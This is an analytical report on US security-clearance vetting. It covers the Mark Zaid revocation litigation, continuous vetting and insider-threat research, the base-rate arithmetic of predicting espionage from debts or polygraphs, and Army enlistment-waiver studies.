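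Paying for sex could plausibly create a security risk by exposing a person to blackmail. A 2015 Justice Department memo, still in force for the department's own staff, warns that it "invites extortion, blackmail and leaks of sensitive or classified information". The risk for a particular applicant depends largely on who already knows. Someone who paid for sex once, legally, 12 years ago and has told both the FBI and his wife would be hard to blackmail over it. An automatic bar can increase the risk, as it did for gay employees, because an applicant who expects instant rejection has a strong reason to hide the episode. If he is hired, he then has a secret that could lose him his job. The lawyer Daniel Meyer told the Los Angeles Times that admitting to having paid for sex was typically a "death knell" at the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency.

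The remaining bars are rough substitutes for an individual link between conduct and risk. Recency, repetition and abuse of trust all bear on whether someone is still a risk. But like fixed limits in general, the bars ignore individual circumstances, so the bureau will reject a man nine years after a single visit to a legal brothel without asking whether anyone could use the visit against him.

### Clearances revoked by name

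Requiring an individual link between conduct and security risk does little for an applicant if nobody can make the government show one. President Trump tested this on 22 March 2025, when he ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of people he named. PBS News' *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* reports that he named Zaid and 14 others, including former President Joe Biden and New York attorney general Letitia James. Axios' *Judge blocks Trump effort to yank whistleblower attorney's security clearance* (2025) also lists former vice president Kamala Harris and former secretary of state Antony Blinken. In his memorandum, Trump stated that their access was "no longer in the national interest" and cited no conduct under any guideline.

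Zaid had held a clearance for more than 20 years, which he needed to advise clients from the intelligence agencies. In 2019 he represented the whistleblower whose complaint about the President's dealings with Ukraine led to an impeachment, and the President called him a "sleazeball" at a rally. In February 2025 Zaid sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. He lost his clearance the next month. His *Complaint* (2025), filed in May, called this "improper political retribution".

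On 23 December 2025, Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted Zaid a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds while the case continues. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Ali found that no agency had assessed Zaid individually, which the government conceded, and that Zaid's work for clients opposed to the government was the "sole reason" for the revocation. He concluded that Zaid was likely to prove violations of free speech, due process and the right to counsel.

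Ali had to explain why the case could proceed despite *Egan* and *Lee*, a later D.C. Circuit decision that bars even constitutional challenges to the merits of a clearance decision. He reasoned that courts may not second-guess an official's prediction about a person but may ask whether the government used a lawful process, and that no official had made such a prediction here. He also held that the "national interest" is vaguer than national security. That point is weaker than the rest, because the Department of Defense's own rules for contractors ask whether a clearance is "clearly consistent with the national interest". Those rules, however, also list criteria and promise written reasons and a hearing.

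The ruling therefore enforces much less than a nexus requirement. The government must assess the person, but courts cannot review whether the assessment makes sense. If DCSA had opened an ordinary review of Zaid and recorded a poor reason under Guideline E, *Lee* would probably have kept Ali from examining it. National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors* describes a similar case. The CIA stopped processing Nathan Mowery for a post after a psychological evaluation, and he alleged religious discrimination. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his claim because hearing it would have meant reviewing the agency's judgement of his reliability.

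Zaid also had advantages that an ordinary applicant lacks. His due process claim relied partly on officials' public attacks on him, and Ali agreed with the government that losing a clearance does not by itself damage someone's reputation. The order covers only Zaid, and agencies can still revoke his clearance through the normal procedure.

Law360's *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid* reports that the government said it would reinstate Zaid's clearance while it appealed. It filed the appeal on 6 January 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*. Three judges of the D.C. Circuit heard it on 14 May, together with the government's appeals over similar orders against four law firms. Law and Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* reports that the judges spent much of the argument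 on whether courts have any say in the matter.

The government argued that courts cannot review the revocation of a security clearance. Judge Cornelia Pillard asked about a future Democratic president who revoked the clearance of every lawyer with a Republican client. Law and Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders* reports that the government's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, agreed that no court could review that decision and named impeachment, elections and new legislation as the only remedies. Foretek (2026), in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*, adds that the government took the same view of a revocation based on race, religion or a refusal to pay the president a $1 million bribe.

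The D.C. Circuit appears not to have ruled yet. On 19 November 2026, Paul Clement, who argued for the law firms, was still discussing what might happen if its judges disagreed. He said he could see the government going to the Supreme Court (Simson, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*, 2026). More lawsuits may follow. Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, announced in August that he would sue to get his clearance back (Associated Press, *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration*, 2026).

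If Ali's reasoning survives, the government will have to make an individual judgement before it revokes a clearance, and people like Zaid will be able to enforce that requirement. The agencies and boards such as DOHA's, which presume a link between conduct and risk from the start, will still decide whether the judgement identifies a real one.

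## The case for watching people in post instead of predicting

An adjudicator who insists on a clear link between conduct and security is still making a forecast, often at the start of a career that may last 30 years. Some critics doubt that anyone can make such forecasts well. They would put less effort into forecasting and more into watching people in post, helping those who get into trouble, and limiting how much damage any one person can do.

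Supporters of watching people in post can point to Aldrich Ames. He joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in April 1985, when he was drinking heavily and short of money during a divorce. Investigators vetting him at 21 could not have foreseen that he would be going through a divorce at 43. The useful evidence appeared later, in plain view, when he paid cash for a house worth about half a million dollars on a government salary. The FBI did not arrest him until 1994.

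Limits on access don't depend on predicting anyone's conduct. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 1,000 employees would steal a certain file if they could. Vetting that screens out half of them cuts the risk to 1 in 2,000. If the employer instead requires a second person to approve every use of the file, a thief succeeds only when that person is also dishonest or isn't paying attention. The two-person rule reduces the risk more than the vetting does if the second person checks properly more than about half the time.

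Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, lists five things that espionage requires: opportunity, the idea of doing it, a motive, weak internal constraints and weak external ones. Vetting at entry mostly tests the internal constraints. An employer can act on several of the others for as long as the person stays. Tighter access reduces opportunity, help with debts may remove a motive, and monitoring strengthens the external constraints. If all five are necessary, removing any one prevents espionage, even if the employer has misjudged the person's character.

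### Evidence that insiders change

Herbig's figures come from a database kept by PERSEREC, the Defense Department's personnel security research centre. The department set up the centre in 1986 after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for about 20 years. The database covers 209 Americans who began espionage or closely related crimes between 1947 and 2015. Some never faced trial because they defected, died or received immunity. Researchers used a codebook to code each case from press reports, books and other open sources.

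| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Under 30 when they began | 38% | 56% | 16% |
| 40 or over when they began | 24% | 24% | 51% |
| Money among the motives | 41% | 45% | 28% |

Half of the most recent group began spying at 40 or later, when many people with clearances have held them for years. That fits with people changing in post, although age is only a rough guide to when someone was cleared. Sixty percent of the group volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited about a quarter, and family or friends recruited the rest. Disgruntlement, which an employer can influence to some extent, was among the more common motives.

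A growing share of the spies, though, had no clearance. Neither a clearance investigation nor monitoring of clearance holders would have covered them, so for them the argument for limiting access is stronger than the argument for monitoring.

In 2013 the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), then the British government's adviser on protective security, published an analysis of about 120 insider cases from public and private employers. In about 76 percent of the cases, the employee acted on their own initiative after joining. In another 15 percent, outsiders recruited or exploited someone already in post, and in only about 6 percent had the employee joined intending to abuse their access. Even a perfect test of intentions at entry would therefore have stopped very few of these cases.

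Most of the cases in CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems* involved theft of information, illegal lookups, sabotage, fraud, or help with an outside attack. Some employees had used USB sticks to install malware that contacted an attacker. An employer can block USB ports without knowing which employee to distrust.

Both collections are biased in favour of the critics of vetting because they contain only people whom an employer let in, or who otherwise got hold of secrets. They can't show how many others vetting kept out. Imagine that 100 people apply intending to spy and vetting stops 95. If another 45 employees turn to espionage later, only 5 of the 50 known spies will have joined with bad intentions. A researcher may then conclude that infiltration hardly matters, without seeing that vetting prevented most of it.

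The CPNI percentages also measure intent, while adjudicators mostly look for weaknesses of character. An employee who turned to fraud in his sixth year may already have had a record of dishonesty when he applied. CPNI listed poor pre-employment screening among the organisational failings behind its cases, alongside poor management and weak auditing.

### The two cases of 2013

On 16 September 2013 Aaron Alexis, a computer contractor with a Secret clearance, shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. The Navy had granted the clearance in 2008, despite a 2004 arrest for shooting out the tyres of a car. In 2010 police in Texas arrested him for firing a gun through his ceiling, but he kept his clearance. Six weeks before the killings he told police in Rhode Island that people were following him and sending vibrations through his hotel walls. The police told the local naval base, and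 his employer briefly withdrew him from work, but nobody reviewed his clearance. Officials then reinvestigated Secret clearances only every ten years and Top Secret ones every five (Vergun, 2021, *All DOD personnel now receive continuous security vetting*), so Alexis's next review would have come in about 2018.

Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, had given journalists many of its secrets that June. A private company had reinvestigated him only two years earlier, and officials later found gaps in its work.

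Before either case, a 2008 executive order had made clearance holders subject to "continuous evaluation", meaning checks between reviews, but agencies had done little to build it. After the Navy Yard shooting, President Obama ordered a review of vetting, which in early 2014 recommended that agencies introduce it faster. The Defense Department began a trial on about 100,000 people that autumn, and in 2015 Congress required agencies to run automated record checks between reinvestigations. By October 2021, Vergun reported, the department had enrolled all of its roughly 3.6 million clearance holders.

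Continuous vetting fits the Alexis case much better than the Snowden case. A check of police records should have found Alexis's 2010 arrest within days. It would have missed the Rhode Island episode, because the police made no arrest and the warning depended on people reporting it. Snowden had no comparable arrest to find. The more relevant response to him was the two-person rule that the National Security Agency announced for its system administrators, which limited what an administrator could copy alone.

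### What an alert sets off

Continuous vetting raises an alert when an automated check finds a record on an enrolled person. Staff first check whether the record concerns the right person, whether it matters to security, and whether he or someone else has already reported it. They close minor cases. In serious cases, an investigator gathers the facts and an adjudicator uses the same 13 guidelines to decide whether the person keeps his eligibility.

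DCSA continuously vets about 4.18 million people, according to its *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025). About 948,000 of those enrolled are contractors, according to Jamison's *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (2026). Agencies have already enrolled the staff in national security posts, and enrolment among public-trust staff rose from 35 percent to 54 percent in the spring of 2026. The Performance Accountability Council nevertheless rated its progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

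The council reported in its previous review that the system produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts a quarter for every 100 people enrolled, which would be about 47,000 across 4.18 million people. But agencies seem to count alerts differently. Jamison reports that the Department of Homeland Security alone handled more than 500,000 in a recent quarter, with an average review time of 13 days. It classed 92 percent as low risk, 6 percent as medium and 2 percent as high. That leaves some 10,000 high-risk alerts to look at closely, and most of the people behind them will presumably never harm anyone. The next section discusses this problem of rare events.

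DCSA estimates that continuous vetting finds problems three years earlier for high-risk posts, which include those with Top Secret access, and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones. These gains look a little high. If a problem arises at a random point between reviews, the next review is on average two and a half years away in a five-year cycle and five years away in a ten-year cycle. The old reviews often started late and then took months, which may explain the difference. The estimates measure how soon officials learn of a problem, such as a drink-driving arrest, but learning of it sooner doesn't necessarily prevent a leak.

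The alerts have also created a new queue of cases waiting for an investigator, which tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. At an advisory committee meeting in September, LaToya Coleman of the contractor MANTECH said that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new posts. DCSA said it sometimes had trouble reaching the people concerned. In a Government Accountability Office survey described in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 a mixed bag for agencies, contractors so far*, 35 percent of contractors had difficulty getting information after an alert on one of their employees, and a manager who doesn't know what the alert is about can't offer much support.

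### What software decides

DCSA has also begun using AI in background checks. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official saying the agency wants AI to make "these little tiny decisions, and then bring that up to a human".

That arrangement leaves the final judgement with a person, but errors in the software's small decisions add up. Suppose the software makes 50 decisions on one file, such as whether two records refer to the same man, and has a 99 percent chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one decision is wrong. The person can correct a mistake he sees, but if the software wrongly leaves out a record, he may never know it existed.

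A service called eVetting already decides some less complex cases without human review. In 2025, 34 agencies used it to make more than 102,000 favourable decisions. The council doesn't describe it as AI. The rules the council mentions for that year include a class of public-trust investigations, so not all of these were clearance decisions. A person with a clean file has nothing to explain, so automating approvals is easier to defend than automating refusals, but it also means that nobody looks at the file of someone who is hiding something if that file is clean.

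David Cattler, who led DCSA until September 2025, said in a Military Times article about the screening of academic researchers, *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026), that automated tools are good at finding patterns in large datasets but that human analysts have to assess "context and intent".

DCSA's insider threat centre takes a similar approach. Its director, James Shappell, said in a webinar covered by MeriTalk that the centre was matching its data to structured professional judgement tools. With these tools, a trained assessor works through a research-based list of warning signs and then forms an overall view. The two tools he named assess workplace violence and terrorist radicalisation. They might have helped with Alexis, but they were not designed to find someone quietly copying files.

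### Conduct, silence and motive

Cattler's remark points to the main difficulty with replacing prediction with monitoring. After an alert that a cleared engineer has been arrested for drunk driving, someone must still decide whether the arrest reflects a lasting trait, whether it bears on his ability to protect secrets, and whether he is likely to keep his promise to stop drinking. Adjudicators ask the same questions about applicants. Monitoring provides fresher evidence, which is a real advantage, but letting him keep his access still requires a prediction about his conduct.

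Surveillance may also lead employees to hide their problems. An employee who expects to lose his job if he admits to depression or a lost document has a reason to keep quiet, and his employer can't help him if he does. Winkie (2023), in *Mental health not costing many troops security clearances, data shows*, calls the fear about mental health a "pervasive myth". Under SEAD 4, seeking counselling is not in itself a mark against anyone. But data on lost clearances don't include the people who stayed away from a doctor, and the fear can deter them just as much even if it is mistaken.

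In theory, continuous vetting could encourage people to be honest about some problems. A man with unpaid debts might once have hoped to clear them before his next review. Now a credit check will probably reveal them within months, so he gains less by hiding them and can be judged more favourably if he reports them first. People don't have the same reason to report drinking, despair or a security mistake that left no record, because they may still be able to hide them.

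Colleagues could fill some of these gaps, but they often say nothing. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* describes an experiment in which researchers at the American non-profit sent employees three messages modelled on real approaches by foreign recruiters, each more obvious than the last. No more than 39 percent of the employees reported them. This suggests that a system that relies on tips will miss a lot, and reporting a friend is presumably harder than reporting a stranger. The experiment doesn't show that surveillance caused the employees' silence.

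Records are an especially poor guide to motive. Sixty-eight percent of the spies in Herbig's most recent group were not paid, so a financial check would have found no income from spying. Divided loyalties, the second most common motive at 22 percent, don't show up in a credit file. Personality is no easier to use, since *Assessing the Mind of the Malicious Insider* notes that the narcissistic and antisocial traits common among spies "relatively rarely" lead people to commit malicious acts.

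The Pentagon has looked for technology that could help it assess what people think and feel. Military Times' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026) describes official slides on AI tools that would analyse speech and emotion in clearance interviews, with a target of 75 percent accuracy in reading an interviewee's feelings. Research suggests that AI analysis of speech, voices or faces detects lies about half the time, no better than chance. In the autumn of 2026, DCSA said its current polygraph research excluded large language models and the analysis of faces and voices. It didn't say whether researchers were still developing other models to spot deceptive language.

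### Vetting and aftercare together

Ana Montes's case is difficult for anyone who would rely only on watching people in post. She agreed to work for Cuba before the Defense Intelligence Agency hired her in 1985, and spied from inside it until her arrest in 2001. She acted from conviction, took almost no money, and memorised documents instead of carrying them out. Nothing in her bank account or police record would have raised an alert. A colleague's suspicion in 1996 led to an interview, but she got through it, and it took other intelligence to identify her. She had also passed the vetting of the time, so her case doesn't show that prediction works either.

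Paul Martin, a British security specialist, treats vetting as part of the same system as aftercare, the British term for supporting and monitoring people already in post. In *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, Martin and Mercer (2025) write that personnel security should ensure that people with access are trustworthy *and* remain so. They consider insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside power to be potentially the most harmful. One spy like Montes can do more damage than many petty frauds, which is a reason to keep some vetting before people get access, even if infiltrators are few.

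On this view, the first decision matters less if the employer keeps watching people in post. An employer can give a doubtful but promising applicant narrow access, watch how he handles it and widen it later, whereas an agency that never looks again has more reason to refuse him. Martin and Mercer admit that many established methods of personnel security have limited evidence of effectiveness, and that applies to aftercare as much as to vetting. An employer who uses both still has to decide how much to spend on each, and can't settle that by counting alerts or spies who passed their vetting.

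## Does past misconduct predict security breaches?

Employers have more reason to spend money on vetting people before giving them access if a bad record predicts harm. Adjudicators and their critics disagree about whether it does, but research could in principle settle this factual question.

### How the 2011 review sorted the evidence

The ODNI reviewers tried to check the guidelines against research. They hired a consulting firm specialising in workplace psychology to search the literature. They also held separate discussions with outside academics who had no background in vetting and with senior security staff from 17 agencies.

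The consultants sorted what they found into three levels:

- *Level 1* concerns harmful security acts themselves, from minor violations to espionage.
- *Level 2* concerns conduct that resembles those acts, such as counterproductive behaviour at work.
- *Level 3* covers anything else of interest, such as whether a personality test predicts later trouble.

For example, a study comparing spies' debts with their colleagues' debts would be Level 1 evidence, and a study of whether indebted shop workers steal more would be Level 2.

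The reviewers then asked whether each item in the guidelines was a valid indicator. They defined an indicator as an observable pattern that would be highly unlikely if the hidden quality were absent. They accepted three ways of validating an indicator and tried them in order, best first. They looked for statistical data linking the item to the quality, then for a large enough body of experience. As a last resort, they accepted an argument from first principles if the link was basic enough to be self-evident.

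Their definition is demanding, and much of what adjudicators look at doesn't meet it. For example, so many Americans have tried an illegal drug that past use is not unlikely in a reliable person.

The main finding was a "paucity of Level 1 evidence". There was so little research on actual security breaches that the reviewers thought the guidelines would have to rest on something other than statistics, which in practice meant experience and argument.

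Adjudicators learn little from experience about how well they predict breaches. One outside expert told the reviewers that adjudicators need constant feedback and don't get it, because spying is rare. Most adjudicators will probably finish their careers without learning that anyone they cleared was a spy. They also can't learn what the people they refused would have done if cleared. The reviewers took agreement among security staff as a sign that experience supported the staff's opinions. But people who work under the same rules can easily share the same mistakes, as officials did about gay employees in the 1950s.

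Reasoning from first principles can also leave an open question unnoticed. The reviewers commissioned no literature search on Guideline K because they thought it would amount to a search for "the security relevance of security infractions". Security violations obviously matter to security, but it isn't obvious how often people who commit one go on to commit another. If half of them do, adjudicators are right to treat a past violation so severely. If most learn from the first and become more careful than their colleagues, the severity is a mistake. The review didn't measure this rate, even though past violations are the adjudicators' strongest case for relying on past conduct.

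### Crime, drugs and money

The consultants found that a criminal past predicts other kinds of rule-breaking in a range of workplaces. They also found that people with low self-control and low conscientiousness are more likely to commit crimes and to misbehave at work. This supports the adjudicators' idea that different kinds of misconduct can come from one lasting trait. But the consultants found no direct evidence of how much a criminal past raises the risk of a security violation.

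Adjudicators learn to give a crime less weight if the person seems unlikely to reoffend. The consultants also pointed out that this assumes such people are less likely to break security rules, and they found no direct test of that assumption.

Criminal records are also an incomplete measure of crime. The reviewers cited FBI figures showing that police solved only 18.6 percent of property crimes and 47.1 percent of violent crimes in 2009. A researcher who compares people with and without records will therefore put many undetected offenders in the group without records, which makes criminal conduct look less predictive than it is. This strengthens the case for the adjudicators' theory that past misconduct predicts breaches, but it doesn't help them apply the theory, because they also have to work from the records.

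The consultants concluded that teenage drug use that does not continue into adulthood "is not a risk". Among adults, however, the reviewers reported a robust link between alcohol or drug use and bad behaviour at work, including aggression. The consultants advised giving a history of drug or alcohol problems more weight when it came with money trouble, arrests, injuries at work or impulsive behaviour.

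Financial problems had the best support as a predictor. The consultants found that they tend to precede security violations, as well as white-collar crime and misconduct at work. They suggested that this is because debt gives people a motive to sell secrets, and because people who get into debt tend to have traits, such as impulsiveness, that lead to other trouble. An applicant who has paid off his debts no longer has that motive, but he may still have the traits.

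Some of the evidence came from federal Bureau of Prisons employees who had answered questions about their finances on a vetting form. Of those who admitted at least one financial problem, 33.1 percent later engaged in counterproductive behaviour at work, compared with 18.1 percent of the others. The misconduct that financial history predicted included theft and illegally soliciting items of value, but also failure to pay debts, so the result partly reflects earlier financial problems predicting later ones.

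The difference was much larger for gambling. In a study by Meyer and Stadler that the reviewers cited, 21.7 percent of pathological gamblers had embezzled money, compared with 1.1 percent of recreational gamblers. The reviewers considered embezzlement roughly comparable to espionage because both involve a trusted insider who steals secretly.

### Forty spies and forty other people

The review included one useful piece of Level 1 evidence, a 2003 dissertation in which Terry Thompson compared 40 recent spies with 40 demographically similar people who had not spied. He found substantive financial problems in 19 of the spies and 4 of the others.

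It is tempting to conclude that someone with serious debts is quite likely to be a spy. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why that is wrong. The first step is to work out how much more common the evidence is among spies than among other people, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio:

**(19 ÷ 40) / (4 ÷ 40) = 0.475 / 0.10 = 4.75**

The second step is to multiply the odds that the person was a spy before the evidence came in by this ratio. Nobody knows how many cleared people are spies, but suppose it is 1 in 10,000, or odds of 1 to 9,999. Then:

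**(1 / 9,999) × 4.75 ≈ 1 / 2,105**

So a cleared person with serious financial problems has about a 1 in 2,100 chance of being a spy. Among a million cleared people, there would be 100 spies, and about 48 of them would have financial problems, but so would about 100,000 of the honest people.

Financial problems are real evidence, since they make someone nearly five times as likely to be a spy. Yet an agency that removed everyone who had them would lose about 100,000 honest employees to get rid of 48 spies, and would miss the other 52. A clean financial record isn't very reassuring either, because it lowers the chance that someone is a spy only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 17,000.

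Under the threshold described earlier, an adjudicator could still defend refusing people at a risk of 1 in 2,100 if the harm from a breach would be more than about 2,100 times the value of a good employee. Above about 17,000 times that value, the agency would have to refuse people with clean finances as well, so the financial evidence changes the decision only when the harm falls between those two figures.

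The figure of 4.75 is itself shaky. With only 40 people in each group, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 13. Several things could also bias it:

- The 40 were known spies, and a trail of payments or debts can help investigators catch someone. Spies like Ana Montes, who took almost no money, may be harder to find and so underrepresented.
- Investigators look into a spy's finances very thoroughly after an arrest, and are likely to find problems that would go unnoticed in an ordinary colleague.
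- Some spies' problems began long after they were first vetted, as Aldrich Ames's did, so no adjudicator could have used them at the start.
- Agencies had already turned away some applicants with bad debts. If those were the riskiest people, the ratio among all applicants would be higher than it is among people who got in.

The first three probably make debt look more useful to an adjudicator than it is, while the last has the opposite effect. The reviewers concluded that the most any financial data can predict is "a slightly increased susceptibility to espionage".

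### Ten spies among 10,000 people

The same arithmetic applies to any attempt to find a few dangerous people in a large group. The best-known example is in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council's review of the evidence on lie detectors, particularly for security screening.

The committee imagined giving a polygraph test to 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which was higher than the research gave reason to expect. If examiners set the threshold strictly enough to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. A more lenient threshold reduces that number to 39, but then 8 of the spies pass.

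Thompson's figures allow a rough comparison. If 47.5 percent of spies and 10 percent of everyone else have financial problems, the same 10,000 people would divide as follows:

| Warning sign | Spies with it | Others with it | Chance that a person with it is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails a sensitive polygraph | 8 | 1,598 | 1 in 201 |
| Fails a strict polygraph | 2 | 39 | 1 in 21 |
| Has financial problems | About 5 | 999 | 1 in 211 |

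Serious debt is therefore about as informative as failing the sensitive polygraph, which the committee considered too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. The chances in the table are also ten times too high if spies are as rare as 1 in 10,000.

Under the whole-person concept, adjudicators weigh warning signs together rather than relying on one. This makes sense if the signs are independent, because several weak signs can then add up to a strong one. Suppose a person starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a spy. If they have debts and a second sign that is equally informative and independent of debt, the chance rises to about 1 in 440. A third such sign would raise it to about 1 in 94. But debts, drug use and arrests often go together, and if one impulsive temperament explains all three, the second and third add much less than the first. The committee saw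 good theoretical reasons for combining screening methods, but found no serious research on doing so.

Doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests because they can follow a positive result with a better test. The committee pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up. It recommended that agencies, if they use the polygraph at all, treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further and never as grounds for action against an employee. Agencies could treat a bad record the same way. A polygraph examiner can't establish why someone's pulse jumped, but an investigator can find out whether a debt came from gambling or a hospital bill. However, nobody has shown how well such an investigation distinguishes future spies from other people in debt.

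Screening can also improve security without predicting who will commit a breach. The committee thought polygraphs probably deter some violations, discourage some bad applicants and lead some people to confess. Background checks may have similar benefits, which a count of spies caught would not measure.

The committee also asked whether past drug use predicts future spying, but it had no evidence that answered the question. It raised the question as an example of how much the known behaviour can differ from the feared behaviour.

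### People the Army admitted despite a record

The obvious way to test a rule that excludes people is to admit some of them and see how they do. Agencies that grant clearances don't do this on purpose, but the American armed forces do something close to it. A recruit who fails an enlistment standard, for example because of a criminal conviction or a positive drug test, can ask for a waiver. The services then record how the recruits they admit with waivers perform.

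*An Empirical Assessment of the U.S. Army's Enlistment Waiver Policies*, a 2021 RAND study by Asch, Hansen and colleagues, followed people who joined the Army between fiscal years 2001 and 2012, until 2018 at the latest. It compared recruits with a given type of waiver to otherwise similar recruits without it, on outcomes such as demotion, failure to finish the first term, and reasons for leaving early.

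The results for recruits with waivers were mixed, and on some measures they did better than other recruits, although the researchers had expected them to do worse across the board. The clearest bad results involved the same problem recurring. Among recruits who left early, those with a drug or alcohol waiver were more likely than others to leave because of drug abuse, and those with a health waiver were more likely to leave because of their health. Those with a waiver for a serious traffic offence were about 53 percent more likely to leave because of a serious offence.

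These results give some support to the people who ask for a nexus. Past drug use predicted later drug use better than it predicted poor performance in general. If the same is true of cleared staff, a past security violation should predict another one better than an arrest or a marijuana habit does.

Marijuana mattered less when it was the only thing on a recruit's record. Recruits with a documented history of marijuana but no misconduct offence were no more likely than others to have their "favorable person status" suspended, a common disciplinary measure. The researchers also found no strong evidence that recruits from states that had legalised the drug did worse.

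The marijuana results have a serious weakness, however. Only 0.2 percent of the recruits had a documented history of marijuana use, when about two in five Americans aged 12 or over had tried it. The comparison group must therefore have included many users with no recorded history. Asch and colleagues acknowledge that recruits and recruiters can hide such histories, and that this makes the estimated effects too small.

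Older and newer studies of waivers have mostly found modest effects. CNA (2020), a research organisation that works for the Navy, found in a literature review that a waiver was rarely associated with more than a 5 percent increase in the likelihood of a bad outcome. Waivers for a positive drug or alcohol test were the exception, with an 8 to 15 percent increase in the number who left early. Lacking a high-school diploma predicted bad outcomes more strongly than having a waiver. Asch and colleagues found that a diploma, a good aptitude score or being at least 22 often offset some or all of the extra risk of poor performance and misconduct.

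Averages for individual recruits can miss harm to the people around them, and an agency that judges applicants one at a time would miss it too. Asch and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Murphy, who looked at Army units rather than individuals. Soldiers were more likely to commit serious misconduct if more of their peers had joined on conduct waivers, and the effect was concentrated among younger soldiers.

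### Recruits with felony records

In *Does a Criminal Past Predict Worker Performance?* (2018), Lundquist, Pager and Strader followed 1.3 million people who enlisted in the armed forces between 2002 and 2009, including some with felony-level records. According to UMass Amherst, where Lundquist taught, recruits with felony waivers were 32 percent more likely to reach the rank of sergeant than similar recruits without a felony history. They were no more likely to leave because of poor performance.

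The services discharged 6.6 percent of the former offenders for an offence, compared with 5 percent of the others. An early draft had reported no difference in discharges for misconduct. The former offenders' risk of dying in service was also 80 percent higher, which the researchers thought was probably because the services gave them more dangerous jobs.

A felony record was associated with 16 extra discharges for an offence per 1,000 recruits. If the services had refused 1,000 recruits with felony records, they would have turned away 66 who were later discharged for an offence and 934 who were not, many of whom earned promotion. An employer worried about theft might still prefer the group with the 5 percent rate, but the difference is much smaller than the stigma of a felony record suggests.

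Civilian evidence is thinner. Minor, Persico and Weiss found that employees with criminal records stayed in their jobs much longer than other workers and were less likely to quit. This benefits employers who pay for training, but it is weak evidence of honesty, and these employees may have stayed only because they had fewer other offers.

### Why the waiver results don't settle the matter

The services screened former offenders before admitting them. Lundquist and colleagues describe a "whole person" review that considers the recruit's age at the time, the seriousness of the offence, his references and a personal interview. A felony waiver needs approval from the highest level of the recruiting command. Those they admitted were probably much better prospects than the average person with a felony record.

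The better a reviewer is at screening applicants, the less a felony record will seem to matter among the people admitted. In an invented example, 1,000 people with felony records apply, and 200 of them would get into trouble again. A skilled reviewer admits 300, of whom 18 get into trouble. That is 6 percent, hardly more than the rate for everyone else, so a researcher who sees only those 300 may conclude that a felony record means little. Yet the rate among the 700 whom the reviewer refused is 26 percent.

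Both sides can therefore cite these studies. Critics can say that many people with bad records became good soldiers, so a record alone is a poor reason to refuse anyone. Adjudicators can reply that they don't refuse people for a record alone, and that the military succeeded by using the same kind of individual review they use. That reply is partly fair, but the services also showed that they could admit many people whom a stricter reviewer would have rejected, and adjudicators must resolve every doubt against the applicant.

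Researchers can partly avoid the selection problem because the Army's needs change, so similar applicants could get a waiver in one year and not in another. The share of recruits with waivers rose to about 20 percent in 2008, when the Army was short of people for Iraq and Afghanistan, and fell to 11 percent in 2012. Asch and colleagues simulated a large increase in waivers and projected little change in the overall performance of a year's recruits. They warn that they did not design their study to estimate the effects of a policy change, and that their projections assume past patterns will hold.

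The researchers measured promotions, discharges and early departures, not leaks. A sergeant who does well on those measures can still photograph a classified map.

### What adjudicators are trying to predict

Adjudicators have a good answer to the objection that spies are rare. They mainly want to know whether someone is generally unreliable, and unreliable people are much more common. An unreliable employee might leave a safe open or take a file home, and a foreign intelligence service might benefit from his carelessness even if he never meant to help it.

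Predicting employee misconduct produces far fewer false alarms per correct prediction than predicting espionage, because misconduct is much more common. In the Bureau of Prisons study, about one in three employees with financial problems later misbehaved. An employer who rejected everyone with such problems would turn away about two satisfactory people for each unsatisfactory one, compared with about 2,100 for each spy.

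The argument for refusing people even at a very low risk assumed that a breach would be a disaster, but most everyday misconduct is not. If the typical lapse harms an employer about as much as a good employee benefits it, the threshold for refusal is 50 percent, and the employer should hire the people with a one in three risk. Adjudicators can't combine the harm from espionage with the predictability of petty misconduct in the same calculation. They need evidence about misconduct between those extremes, such as violations serious enough to expose secrets, but research on it is the scarcest.

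Critics add that the government seldom measures the outcome that adjudicators say they are predicting. This is harder to excuse than the lack of data on spies, because studies of more common outcomes can be much smaller. If 5 percent of ordinary employees commit a recordable security violation over some period, and 10 percent of those with a certain kind of record do, about 435 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. DCSA continuously vets millions of people, and agencies already investigate security violations, so the government could compare the two sets of records without clearing any extra applicants.

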